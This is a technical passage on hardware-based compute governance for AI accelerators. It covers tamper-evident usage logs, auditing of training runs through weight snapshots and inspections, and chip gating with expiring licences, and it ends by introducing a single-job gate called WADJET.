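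Forward security does not protect records written after an attacker takes control of the machine, because, as Schneier and Kelsey point out, the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants. *Agent Flight Recorder* has the same limit almost three decades later. The module therefore needs to send checkpoints to an auditor often enough that an attacker can destroy little undelivered history. This is possible even in a data centre without an internet connection. Schneier and Kelsey describe versions in which a courier carries the messages needed to start a log, or someone reads about 22 digits over the telephone.

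### What each part exposes

| Interference | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration | The owner changes the FLOP count in an old record | The record no longer matches the signed Merkle root |
| Deletion | The owner removes a record from the middle of the log | The remaining records give the wrong root and the wrong total |
| Truncation | The owner removes the newest records | The latest signed checkpoint gives a higher record count |
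| Rollback | The owner restores an old log together with its old checkpoint | The monotonic counter is ahead of the checkpoint |
| Two conflicting histories | A thief with the signing key shows different logs to two governments | The governments compare checkpoints and find no valid consistency proof |
| Silent gap | The accelerator works while the meter is off or disconnected | Missing regular checkpoints, or evidence from outside the log |

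Truncation is a risk whenever old evidence of a valid log is still available. Zhao and colleagues describe a logger that stores its authentication codes next to the records, so an attacker can delete the newest records and replace the current code with an older one. Their own system, Nitro, prevents this by encrypting the stored codes. An enforcement module allows a simpler remedy, because the auditor can read the current counter and record count directly from it.

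Schneier and Kelsey also use an opening message and a closing record. The opening message commits the machine to keeping a log, so the owner can't delete the whole file and claim that none existed. Once the module has written the closing record and erased its keys, nobody can forge one that ends the log earlier.

Auditors must communicate with each other to find conflicting histories. Laurie and colleagues note that a certificate log could show different versions to different clients, but their specification does not cover a remedy. A working enforcement module would sign only one history, but a broken one might sign several. Modules could make this harder by recording each other's latest hashes, an arrangement Schneier and Kelsey call a hash lattice. To rewrite one module's past, an attacker would then have to change the logs of every module that had recorded its hashes. This would suit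 a training cluster, where the accelerators already exchange data constantly.

These protections work only if someone checks the log. Crosby and Wallach note that a logger can change records without being caught if it is known in advance that nobody will audit the checkpoint covering them. Every checkpoint therefore needs some chance of being audited.

### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has changed or removed its records since the module made them. It is complete if the module recorded everything it was supposed to. Hashes and signatures can prove integrity, but an intact log can still leave out most of the chip's work.

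Zhao and colleagues tested existing operating-system loggers under heavy load and found that the loggers lost between 31 and 98 per cent of events, without any attack. If a logger drops an event before authenticating it, the remaining log can still pass every cryptographic check. Nitro reduced the losses to nearly zero, mainly by handling its buffers better. The tests used system calls from ordinary computers, so they don't predict how many records an accelerator's module would lose. But they show that a designer has to test logging at full speed, and that the module should count any records it drops and include that number in the next checkpoint.

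Another option is to pause computation until events are logged. Zhao and colleagues describe two hardware-backed systems, HardLog and OmniLog, that send each event to non-rewritable storage as it happens. This prevents later changes, but the delays add up when there are many events. An accelerator could keep working while a small buffer in the module filled and pause only if it was full. The owner would then lose computing time if storage was slow, but couldn't use slow storage to get rid of records.

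If a regulator expects a checkpoint every minute from every registered chip, it can easily notice an hour without any. The gap doesn't prove that the chip was working during that hour, so the rules must say how much missing time an owner can explain as maintenance. If the module is running but misses some of the chip's work, the checkpoints will keep arriving and look normal. Only an interlock, a power reading or some other independent measurement can expose such work.

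*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats undeclared work as a separate problem from false declarations. It discusses certificates that describe each AI job, and how a verifier could tell whether the owner had secretly deleted or hidden some of them. To confirm that a chip stays connected to the monitoring system, it suggests encryption, occasional challenges, electrical measurements or tamper-evident cameras. Petrie and colleagues list frameworks for accurately verifying and logging an accelerator's operations among the research that flexHEG still needs.

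### What stays in the module

The module can give each record to the host to store on an ordinary disk, so it doesn't need enough protected memory to hold the whole log. The owner can delete the disk's contents but can't replace them with different records that match the signed root. The rules should therefore treat missing records as a possible violation, and owners should keep backups in case a disk fails.

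To add records to a Merkle tree, the module needs only the roots of the complete groups it has built so far. A log of 26 million records has at most 25 of these roots, each 32 bytes long. With the latest checkpoint's hash, the counter, the time and a signing key, the total is under 1 kilobyte. A small secret state is also less exposed to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like timing or power use. Zhao and colleagues criticise an earlier logger on these grounds for keeping about 3.2 megabytes of keys in memory. Nitro's state took 1.2 kilobytes on a machine with 36 logical cores.

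### How large the log would be

Petrie and Aarne assume ten 1-kilobyte records a second. At that rate, one chip would produce 864 megabytes a day, and about 26 million records, or 26 gigabytes, in 30 days. An inclusion proof would need 25 hashes, or 800 bytes, because log₂ of 26 million is just under 25. The auditor would also need the record itself and the signed checkpoint.

At one gigabyte per second, the log from 100,000 chips would grow by 86 terabytes a day, reaching about 2.6 petabytes in 30 days. That is a lot of storage, but its cost would be small next to the billions of dollars such a cluster costs. Storage becomes impractical only if each module has to keep the whole cluster's log. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a million accelerators would generate 10 gigabytes of log data per second, which is faster than a solid-state drive can write.

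The real log could be far larger, since the earlier calculation for an A100 gave about 18,000 kernels a second. Larger matrices would lower the rate, but probably not to ten a second. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so a kernel lasting a tenth of a second could perform 10¹⁴, enough to multiply two square matrices with about 37,000 rows each. Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows each would take only about 1.1 milliseconds, allowing around 900 such kernels a second. Real chips rarely reach their top speed, but they also run many kernels smaller than these. A measurement from a real training run would be much better evidence than these calculations.

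| Kernels per second | Log per chip per day | Log for 100,000 chips | Inclusion proof after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 864 MB | 1 GB per second | 25 hashes (800 bytes) |
| 1,000 | 86 GB | 100 GB per second | 32 hashes (1,024 bytes) |
| 18,000 | 1.6 TB | 1.8 TB per second | 36 hashes (1,152 bytes) |

The proofs barely grow as the log gets longer, but the log soon needs an impractical amount of storage. At 18,000 kernels per second, the cluster would fill about 4.7 exabytes in 30 days, so the module would have to summarise what it records. For instance, it could describe a repeated sequence of kernels once and record how many times that sequence ran.

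Crosby and Wallach's tree is another way to shrink the log. Each record can have a value attached, and the tree combines these values on the way to the root. If the values are FLOP counts and the tree adds them, the root contains the total. If the values mark training, the auditor can request every marked record, with proof that the owner left none out. The owner could also delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that the deletions followed it. All this relies on the module attaching the right values.

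The checkpoints are far smaller than the detailed records. If each takes 250 bytes, 100,000 modules reporting once a minute would send 25 megabytes a minute. A regulator could easily receive all of them and leave the detailed records at the data centre until an audit.

### Auditing through weight snapshots

A log of kernels shows what operations the chip performed, but an auditor may only want to know whether the chip took part in a forbidden training run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a much sparser log for this purpose. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022.) The scheme is a proposal and assumes that the owner is a covert adversary. It works like this:

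1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly freezes its work and copies the model weights in its memory to storage that the owner controls.
2. The firmware hashes the copy. It keeps the hash in protected memory, or signs it and sends it to a server that the auditor trusts.
3. The owner keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the data in order, the settings and regular copies of the full set of weights. The auditor receives hashes of the transcript.
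4. The auditor chooses chips at random, inspects them and collects their snapshot hashes.
5. The owner shows which transcript produced each snapshot, and the auditor reruns parts of that training to check.

Each chip holds only a slice of the model, but even a slice has millions of weights, and their values depend on all the training so far. A snapshot of them is therefore a good fingerprint of the run. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next snapshot was due could load harmless weights just before it.

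In Shavit's main example, each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average. The protected log then holds about three hashes a month, or 96 bytes, compared with 26 gigabytes of kernel records. The snapshots are much larger, up to 80 gigabytes each on an H100, but the owner stores them and needs to produce only those the auditor requests.

#### Rerunning part of the training

Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so the auditor repeats only some segments. For each one, the auditor picks two consecutive copies of the weights from the transcript, repeats the training steps from the first copy, and checks that the result is close to the second. If 10 per cent of the segments were false, checking 29 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. In a transcript with 1,000 segments, that means repeating about 3 per cent of the training.

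The auditor has to tolerate small differences that arise without tampering, as when a module rechecks single operations, but here they accumulate as training continues. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) deals with a similar problem in GPU benchmarks by calibrating the tolerance on the device itself. It measured differences even between two nominally identical Nvidia cards. That supports calibrating on real hardware, but differences have much longer to grow in a training run than in a benchmark.

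More seriously, the owner might invent a false transcript that still leads to the right snapshot. Shavit's method builds on "proof of learning", which lets someone prove that they trained a model, and researchers have found ways to fool early versions of proof of learning. Shavit's version has to be harder to fool, because the owner knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more than the original cost of training to hide it. Shavit calls a checking method *J*-efficient if it takes at most time *J*, and *F*-hard if nobody can construct, in less than time *F*, a substantially false transcript that will probably pass. The ideal method would have a small *J* and a very large *F*, but finding one was an open problem when Shavit wrote.

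Shavit suggests some partial defences. Every run could start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed, so the owner couldn't present the second half of a long run as a new one. The owner could also commit to the training data and settings before the run, when nobody knows what the snapshots will contain. That works poorly for reinforcement learning, which frontier developers now use a lot, because the model generates much of its training data during the run. Auditors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. That would deter a company that fears being caught but would be awkward in a treaty, since each side would want to know how the other planned to judge it.

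The firmware must also be able to locate the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would require the owner to declare which memory locations will hold weights, training data and usage data. Chips that do other work, such as climate modelling, are even harder to deal with. Shavit had no reliable way to tell which jobs should produce weight snapshots and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the monitored chips. Power classifiers like those of Rahman and Tajdari might now help to narrow the exemption.

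### How many chips to inspect

An owner with a chip in its own laboratory may be able to break the firmware protections and forge the log. Shavit therefore adds physical inspections. Inspectors visit the data centre, or the owner sends the chosen servers to a neutral site after removing any sensitive storage. The inspectors check that the serial number matches the chip they asked for, read the logged hashes, and look for damage to the logging hardware.

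The chance of picking at least one altered chip follows the earlier sampling formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the share of chips altered and *n* is the number inspected. If 1 per cent of chips are altered, 300 inspections give a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, of picking at least one. If only 0.1 per cent are altered, reaching the same chance takes about 3,000 inspections. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

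If inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, *p* effectively falls to 0.5 per cent and they need about 600 inspections. The owner also must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose, or be able to avoid an inspection by reporting a chosen chip lost. Shavit proposes treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt and investigating if many chips go missing.

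Shavit's full formula is more complicated because a chip used in a forbidden run may not have taken a snapshot yet. Suppose the run takes *H* FLOP and lasts *T* days, and the owner has *C* chips that each perform *a* FLOP a day. The run then uses a share *H*/(*aTC*) of the chips. If each chip takes *f* snapshots a day and inspections happen every *T*ₘ days, the chance that a randomly chosen chip provides evidence is at least

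*q* = *H*/(*aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ))

The inspectors need log(1 − *P*)/log(1 − *q*) inspections over the length of the run to catch it with probability *P*, where *q* is the chance that a single inspection catches it. The second factor in *q*, the chance of at least one snapshot between inspections, is 95 per cent if snapshots occur every ten days on average and inspections are monthly.

The table gives Shavit's results for a 90 per cent chance of detection when a run lasts a year on H100s.

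| Size of run | H100s needed | Inspections a year with 100,000 chips | With 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

The scheme looks practical for limits on the largest runs, since sixty inspections a year is a trivial burden for a company with 100,000 accelerators. Catching a run the size of GPT-3 would require inspecting nearly a quarter of the company's chips every year, which is too many. The scheme also can't reliably catch a run until it reaches about 2*H*, twice the threshold, because snapshots from the first *H* FLOP don't show a violation. A regulator could compensate by setting the detection threshold at half the legal limit.

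Stretching a run over more time doesn't help the owner avoid detection much. Fewer chips take part, but inspectors have more opportunities to find them, and Shavit calculates that the chance of detection falls by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for less time makes detection slightly more likely.

Shavit also estimated that monitoring 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The inspection rate is an assumption and could be optimistic if each inspection requires a laboratory examination.

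### Confidentiality and delayed disclosure

Detailed logs could reveal a model's architecture, its training methods and even its data. Hashes let the owner commit to the contents of these logs without showing them. But if a record has only a few thousand plausible versions, the auditor could hash them all and see which matches. The module should therefore add a secret random value to each record before hashing it, and the owner would reveal that value only when disclosing the record.

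Schneier and Kelsey would let auditors read only some types of record. The encryption key for each record depends on its type, so an auditor can have the keys for FLOP counts but not for kernels. The auditor can't use these keys to change records, because the module authenticates records with a separate key. This would suit a regulator that normally needs only totals.

Rerunning training requires the actual weights and data. Shavit suggests doing this on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The owner loads the transcript, and the cluster checks it against the hashes the auditor already has. It then reruns the chosen segments, tests whether the run followed the rules and reports only a pass or a fail, so the auditor never sees the model. Building such a cluster would be difficult for rival governments, since each would worry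 that the other had tampered with it. It might also need several kinds of chip to reproduce different runs accurately.

Petrie and Aarne suggest two simpler arrangements. The owner could keep the logs locally and open them only after an incident, like an aircraft's black box, or regulators could receive them after a set delay, when the secrets in them would be less valuable. In both cases, regulators should get the signed checkpoints immediately, so that the owner can't rewrite the logs in the meantime. Manual audits might still take skilled engineers a long time, especially if developers used very different architectures.

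The right delay depends on what the log is for. Six months may be acceptable for checking a company's reported training compute, because the regulator can still impose a fine afterwards. It would be much too long for a treaty meant to stop a dangerous model from being built, since the training run could finish before anyone read the records. Such a treaty would need at least the FLOP totals immediately, even if the kernels and weights stayed secret for longer.

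## Gating a chip with expiring licences

Even a perfect log only lets other parties react after a chip has broken a rule. To limit what the chip does next, the module needs a gate. The best-developed proposal is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has an unexpired permission from an authoriser, such as a regulator. Petrie has worked out two detailed designs, a firmware update for existing chips and new circuits for future ones.

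### Why an off command fails

An owner who wanted to keep computing could block a "stop" message by unplugging a network cable or moving the server to a shielded room. The chip can't distinguish a message that someone blocked from one that nobody sent, so it would keep running.

A chip gated by expiring licences can run only on the licences it has already received, so an owner who blocks messages to it makes it stop sooner. The owner therefore has a reason to keep the channel open. The disadvantage is that honest owners also lose the use of their chips if they are out of contact for too long.

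### The licence cycle

In Petrie's 2025 design, each gating circuit generates its own random 128-bit nonce, with a new one for every licence. The authoriser signs a separate licence for each nonce it approves. When the circuit receives a licence, it checks the signature, confirms that the licence matches its current nonce and raises its usage allowance. Each operation then lowers the allowance towards zero.

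Only the gating circuit and the authoriser have to be trustworthy. If the owner changes a nonce on the way out or a licence on the way back, the check fails and the chip stays locked. An ordinary processor core on the chip can therefore handle the messages, which leaves less hardware to audit.

### A firmware version for existing chips

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a single licence check in the chip's firmware. A licence is a small signed file containing the chip's device ID, a licence number and an allowance in clock cycles. The paper's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, or 6.8 days on a chip running at 1.7 GHz.

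When the chip starts, the firmware checks the chip's non-volatile memory for a licence with the right device ID, a valid signature and a plausible allowance. The licence number must also be higher than any the chip has used. The firmware records that number, adds the allowance to a meter and lets the chip work. If it finds no valid licence, it requests one and blocks computation. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an owner can't substitute another key without invalidating the manufacturer's signature.

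The design requires three features: firmware verification, rollback protection and protected memory. The first two keep an owner from installing firmware that has no licence check, and protected memory keeps used licences from working again. Petrie rates attestation, tamper evidence and extra meters as less important. With extra meters, the firmware could compare readings and discard the remaining allowance if they differed.

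Protected memory could be the tightest constraint on existing chips. The H100's public documentation doesn't show how much is free. Petrie suggests recording used licences in spare eFuses, which a chip can set only once, and guesses that tens or hundreds of bits may be available. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would allow one licence every 18 days for five years. But the chip loses any remaining allowance when it powers off, so each restart would use up another licence. An owner who restarted a chip every week would use all 100 bits in less than two years.

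The 2024 paper suggests that, at each start, the chip could send the regulator a request containing random data and accept only a reply to that request. The chip would then need no record of old licences, but it couldn't restart without contacting the regulator. Petrie based the 2025 design on this method.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. The task seemed simpler than building the cryptocurrency-mining limits Nvidia introduced in 2021, which had to distinguish mining from other work. CNAS had suggested early licensing firmware for chips exported to places with a high risk of diversion. But no chip company appears to have released such a firmware update by December 2026.

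Distributing the update would also be difficult, because owners of chips already sold would have to install it. The 2024 paper suggests making installation a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. That might persuade a cloud company, but a smuggler who already has working chips would have no reason to install it. Firmware licensing would therefore be most useful on chips that ship with it and can't revert to an earlier version.

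### Thousands of blocks on one chip

By 2025 Petrie considered firmware licensing vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack on a single point of failure. The newer design has thousands of gating circuits, which Petrie calls "security blocks", each with its own random-number source, licence check and allowance. A block could do essential work. In the simplest example, it is a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for 0 or right for 1. If the block has no allowance, it does not forward the packet.

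The design is still a proposal. No prototype or chip layout appears to exist, and the size estimates come from circuits that other researchers designed for other purposes.

Using so many blocks is meant to force an attacker to defeat each one separately. Suppose an attack works on 99.9 per cent of blocks and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The chance that it works on all 10,000 at the first attempt is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005 per cent. With 1,000 blocks, the chance is 37 per cent. If a failed attempt does no damage, though, the attacker can keep trying. Petrie suggests adding circuits that detect such interference and reset the block's allowance.

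The calculation only works if the failures are independent. A mistake in the licence-checking logic would affect every block with the same design, and one message might unlock them all. This is why Petrie wants several different designs on each chip. Using different physical layouts of one design could also help against some physical attacks, but every layout would contain any logical error in that design.

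The chip's security also depends on which operations the blocks control. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker would have to get around every block and in another that disabling the majority would be necessary, and either could be true. If each block controls one small region and the chip can run with some regions switched off, an attacker who defeats a tenth of the blocks might get a tenth of the chip's performance. Placing blocks on routes that all data must use would prevent this. Auditors would have to inspect the layout to confirm that every useful path passes through several blocks.

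The accelerator's designers would have to fit the blocks around circuits with very strict timing. Petrie suggests putting the blocks where signals have time to spare. Ansari points out that the blocks are physically exposed across the chip, with no single protected boundary around them. An enclosure around the whole package, which Petrie lists as a possible addition, could provide one. Each of the thousands of blocks is also a circuit that could wrongly stop a legitimate chip.

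### How large each block would be

Petrie assumes that a block needs about 9,000 logic gates, nearly all of them to check signatures. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but 9,000 gates are too few for a complete signature check.

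The figure comes from Wenger and Hutter's *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (*Smart Card Research and Advanced Applications*, 2011). Their processor takes up 8,958 gate equivalents, a measure of area based on a simple four-transistor gate. That area covers point multiplication, the main calculation in elliptic-curve signatures, which takes 285,000 clock cycles. Checking a complete signature needs more memory, 2,384 bits compared with 1,296 for point multiplication alone.

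A companion paper by Wenger and Hutter (2011), *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations*, gives sizes for complete signature checkers on two slightly larger curves. The last column assumes a clock speed of 100 MHz.

| Circuit | Gates | Transistors at four per gate | Share of an H100 for 10,000 blocks | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's assumption | 9,000 | 36,000 | 0.5% (after rounding up) | Not given |
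| Complete checker, 192-bit prime curve | 15,747 | 63,000 | 0.8% | 14 milliseconds |
| Complete checker, 191-bit binary curve | 16,618 | 66,000 | 0.8% | 9 milliseconds |

A complete block would be well over Petrie's limit of 40,000 transistors, but 10,000 such blocks would still take up less than 1 per cent of the chip. The time taken to check licences hardly matters, because the blocks can run their checks simultaneously and may do so only once a day.

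A bigger concern is that the 9,000-gate processor uses NIST's B-163 curve, whose keys would take roughly 2⁸¹ steps to break by the best general method, compared with about 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit curve. Petrie wants to hardwire the public key into the blocks so that nobody can change it, but then nobody could replace a broken key either. A state that broke one key could unlock every chip that used it. A real design should therefore use at least a 256-bit curve. That would need more memory and time, but the 10,000 blocks together would probably still take up close to 1 per cent of the chip.

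### Nonces and the data they produce

The nonces are long enough that a new one is very unlikely to match any for which the authoriser has already issued a licence. Petrie calculates the chance as about 10⁻²⁵, assuming 36 × 10¹² past licences. Petrie's footnote derives this total from a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, receiving two licences per block per day for five years, but those inputs give 3.65 × 10¹² licences. The printed total fits 10,000 blocks per chip, the number in the area estimate. With 1,000 blocks, the chance would be about 10⁻²⁶. At either probability, an attacker who could test a billion nonces a second for a year would almost certainly fail to find a match.

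A faulty random-number source is much more dangerous. If a design flaw left only 40 of the 128 bits unpredictable, the blocks could produce only about 1.1 trillion nonces, fewer than the number of licences already issued. An owner who had kept old licences could reuse them regularly. Petrie suggests combining several random sources in each block, which is practical because one design needs only about 70 transistors.

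Petrie's estimate of the data leaving each chip, about 10 kilobytes, is too low. A 128-bit nonce takes 16 bytes, so 1,000 blocks would send 16 kilobytes and 10,000 would send 160. These amounts are trivial for a network but could matter for security. With 10,000 blocks per chip and daily licences, a site with 100,000 chips would send out 16 gigabytes a day of random-looking data, which guards couldn't distinguish from encrypted model weights. A thief who replaced the nonces with stolen data could remove a terabyte in about two months, compared with nearly three years at Petrie's 10 kilobytes per chip.

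The authoriser would also have to produce about 230,000 signatures a second to license a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, if every block received two licences a day. It could instead sign one Merkle root covering all of a chip's nonces, and each block would then check a short inclusion proof. This would reduce the number of signatures by a factor of 10,000, but each block would have to do more hashing and the owner would have to send more data back to the chip.

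### Requests that don't identify the chip

The blocks in the main design contain no secrets, which protects them from key theft but also means that a nonce doesn't prove which chip produced it. A company licensed to run 1,000 chips could submit nonces from 1,000 smuggled chips and leave its own switched off. The authoriser would control how many chips were running but not which ones. Petrie suggests separate signing keys for different batches of chips, mainly to limit the damage if someone steals a key. Separate keys would help here only if the smuggled chips came from a different batch than the licensed ones.

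The 2024 design avoids the problem by putting a device ID in each licence. Each of the variants below could also tie a licence to one chip, although Petrie proposes them for other reasons. Even a few hundred such blocks would tie the whole chip to its registered identity, if the chip couldn't work without them.

| Design | How it prevents licence reuse | Does a licence work on only one chip? | Main weakness |
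|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 firmware | Remembers the highest licence number used | Yes, if the device ID is hard to change | One flaw can defeat the only check |
| Main security block | Random nonce | No | The random source may be faulty or biased |
| Without random numbers | Block ID and a counter | Yes | Someone may stop the counter from advancing |
| Without public keys | Random nonce and a shared key | Yes, if every key is different | The block contains a key that someone might extract |
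| Without cryptography | The nonce selects bits of a long secret | Yes, if every secret is different | Each licence reveals part of the secret |

#### Without random numbers

An auditor can't easily confirm that a random-number source is random, so this variant instead joins the block's ID to a count of the licences the block has used. It stores the count in antifuses, another kind of write-once memory. Daily licences for five years would need 1,825 bits, which Petrie rounds up to 2,000, and restarts would use more.

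Writing an antifuse requires a high voltage from outside the block, probably from a circuit that several blocks share. If an attacker disabled that supply, the count would stay the same and an old licence would remain valid. The block should therefore confirm that it has written the new bit before it raises the allowance.

#### Without public keys

To hedge against quantum computers, Petrie would have some blocks use AES, a standard symmetric cipher, with a 256-bit key that the authoriser also holds. If a million chips each had 10,000 such blocks, and every block had its own key, the keys would take up 320 gigabytes. The authoriser could easily store them, but anyone who stole them could issue valid licences for all those blocks.

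Petrie gives 20 square micrometres as the area of an AES core with side-channel protection on a 40-nanometre process, citing Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks*. This figure is almost certainly wrong. A simple gate on that process takes up roughly one square micrometre, so the core would contain only a few dozen gates. Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues needed 2,400 gates for what they believed was the smallest AES core reported at the time, and that core had no side-channel protection and used a shorter key. The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' paper reports an area at least 55 per cent smaller than that of an earlier protected design but gives no absolute size.

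Petrie's conclusion that the blocks would fit still looks correct. If each core needed 6,000 gates, 10,000 cores would use about 0.3 per cent of the H100's transistors. Side channels are a more serious problem, because these blocks hold a secret that could leak. Moradi and colleagues also tested a protected version of their core and found that some sophisticated attacks still worked.

#### Without cryptography

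The last variant would remain secure even if someone broke every cipher. In Petrie's example, the factory writes 10,000 secret bits into each block and gives the authoriser a copy. Each nonce selects 50 of those bits, and a valid licence must contain them. Anyone who sees the licence learns up to 50 bits of the secret. Petrie therefore proposes monthly licences for these blocks and allows for about 100 licences over five years, including some for restarts. An attacker who saw them all could know half the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits of the next licence. That would take about 2²⁵ guesses, or about a year at one guess per second.

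This isn't quite right, because some nonces will select fewer unknown bits than others. If an attacker knows half the secret and guesses the rest, the average chance of success is (¾)⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. At one guess per second, success would take around 20 days on average. However, random nonces would sometimes repeat bits, so 100 licences would on average reveal only about 39 per cent of the secret, and the expected time would then be about two years.

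The safety margin is thin for a five-year-old chip, although each correct guess unlocks only one block for one month. Lengthening the secret to 40,000 bits would fix this. The expected time to guess correctly would then be about 100,000 years, even if 5,000 bits had leaked.

### Counting cycles, operations or time

An allowance can run down in three ways. The 2024 design counts clock cycles because every AI chip can already count them and they closely approximate the time a chip has been in use. The 2025 design counts the operations that pass through each block. A licence could also expire on a set date.

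| What the licence limits | While the chip is powered but idle | How an owner might stretch it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | The allowance falls as long as the clock runs | Slow the clock, which also slows the work |
| Operations in each block | The allowance stays the same | Choose work that makes less use of the gated circuits |
| Calendar time | The licence keeps running down | Slow the module's clock without slowing the accelerator |

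Clock cycles are the best unit for measuring a licence that simply switches the chip on or off. The module doesn't need a trustworthy calendar or a battery to keep it running, and the owner gains nothing by slowing the chip. The owner might tamper with the cycle counter, but the 2024 paper notes that AI chips probably have several clocks that firmware could compare.

Counting operations is awkward with thousands of blocks. A switch on a busy route might handle many times more packets than one elsewhere, so its allowance would reach zero first and could stop the chip while most blocks still had plenty left. The authoriser would have to set a different allowance for each type of block, or give every block enough for the busiest. Counting clock cycles instead seems a worthwhile change to Petrie's design, because all the blocks would run out at about the same time.

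Only a licence that expires by calendar time gives the authoriser a definite date by which a chip will have stopped. With the other two methods, an owner could leave a chip idle and use its remaining allowance months later, though with a cycle count the owner would have to stop the chip's clock without cutting the power. A treaty body that needs a firm deadline would therefore need a reliable real-time clock in each module.

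### How long a licence should last

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that the owner has time to restore a broken connection. The authoriser has to weigh that against the computation the chips could still do after it stopped issuing licences. If *n* chips each perform *a* operations per second and a licence lasts *t* seconds, they could do at most *n* × *a* × *t* more operations. The table assumes H100s running at 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

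| Chips still running | One-day licence | One-week licence | 30-day licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10²² FLOP | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

A government that left a treaty with 100,000 newly licensed H100s could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. A 30-day licence would be far too long for a cluster of that size, but fine for a university with a few hundred chips. Licences could be shorter for larger clusters, as long as owners couldn't secretly combine several small clusters. Newer chips are faster, so they would need shorter licences to keep total compute under the same limit.

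The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a thief who unplugs a chip to move it loses the whole allowance, however long the licence was. Licence length therefore matters most for chips that an owner keeps running where they are. The exception is a chip with spare licences in its memory, which the 2024 design permits to avoid interrupting work unnecessarily.

Spare licences also let an owner prepare for a cut-off. A regulator could limit stockpiling by issuing new licences only after an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. The random nonces in the 2025 design make stockpiling harder, because a licence works only for the block's current nonce and the owner can't collect valid files in advance. The owner could still request several licences one after another and build up a large allowance while the power stayed on. The authoriser should therefore limit how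 many licences it issues, or the blocks should cap the allowance.

### Lost contact and isolated sites

If a network fails, Petrie suggests sending nonces and licences by satellite or carrying them on storage devices. A week-long licence would normally leave enough time for that. But if the power failed too, every chip would restart with an allowance of zero, so a storm that cut off both power and communications could leave a data centre locked after its electricity returned. A server would also need new licences whenever a technician switched it off for routine repairs, so the authoriser would need an automatic service that was always available.

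One answer is to preserve the allowance when the power goes off. According to the 2024 paper, this requires memory that the module can rewrite but the owner can't, since otherwise the owner could restore a larger allowance. The other is to keep one or two short spare licences on the chip. A one-day spare would let the chip restart without outside help and give an owner who defied the authoriser only one extra day. This works with numbered licences but not with random nonces.

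Air-gapped sites, which have no connection to outside networks, face the same choice. With the 2024 design, an owner can email the regulator a list of device IDs and carry the licences for all of them into the site. Nothing else has to leave the site unless the regulator wants proof that the chips have used their earlier licences. With random nonces, someone has to carry new data out for every renewal, and operators of secure sites may object because the nonces could conceal stolen information.

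The block design without random numbers could remove that objection. Its nonces consist of an ID and a count, so an authoriser that knew both could work out the next nonce and prepare its licence without receiving anything from the site. If the authoriser delivered one licence at a time, the owner couldn't build up a stockpile. But a restart would use up a licence, so the site would still need a small reserve or a quick way to request another. Every block on the chip would also have to use this design, because even one block with random nonces would require outgoing messages again.

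## Gating single jobs and the links between chips

A chip with an expiring licence can run any program its owner chooses until the licence expires. A regulator might want finer control. Letting a developer run only an approved model requires a gate that checks each job before it starts, and letting chips work alone but not combine into a large cluster requires a gate on the links between them. One researcher has built and tested a job gate on a chip far smaller than a data-centre GPU, but link gates are still proposals.

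### WADJET, a gate for one job at a time

Host software starts a simple accelerator by writing to its registers, small storage locations that control the hardware. The writes set the data addresses and matrix sizes, and the last one sets a start bit. The accelerator accepts each write separately and runs whatever the registers contain when the start bit is set. Faulty or hostile software can therefore send a result to the wrong address by changing a single write, or repeat an old job by sending the same writes again.

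*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026), a November preprint, puts a gate between the processor and these registers. The prototype runs on a Zynq-7020, which combines an ordinary Arm processor with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), circuits that a designer can configure after manufacture. The wiring gives the processor no address for the accelerator's registers, so every write has to go through the gate. The accelerator needs no changes.

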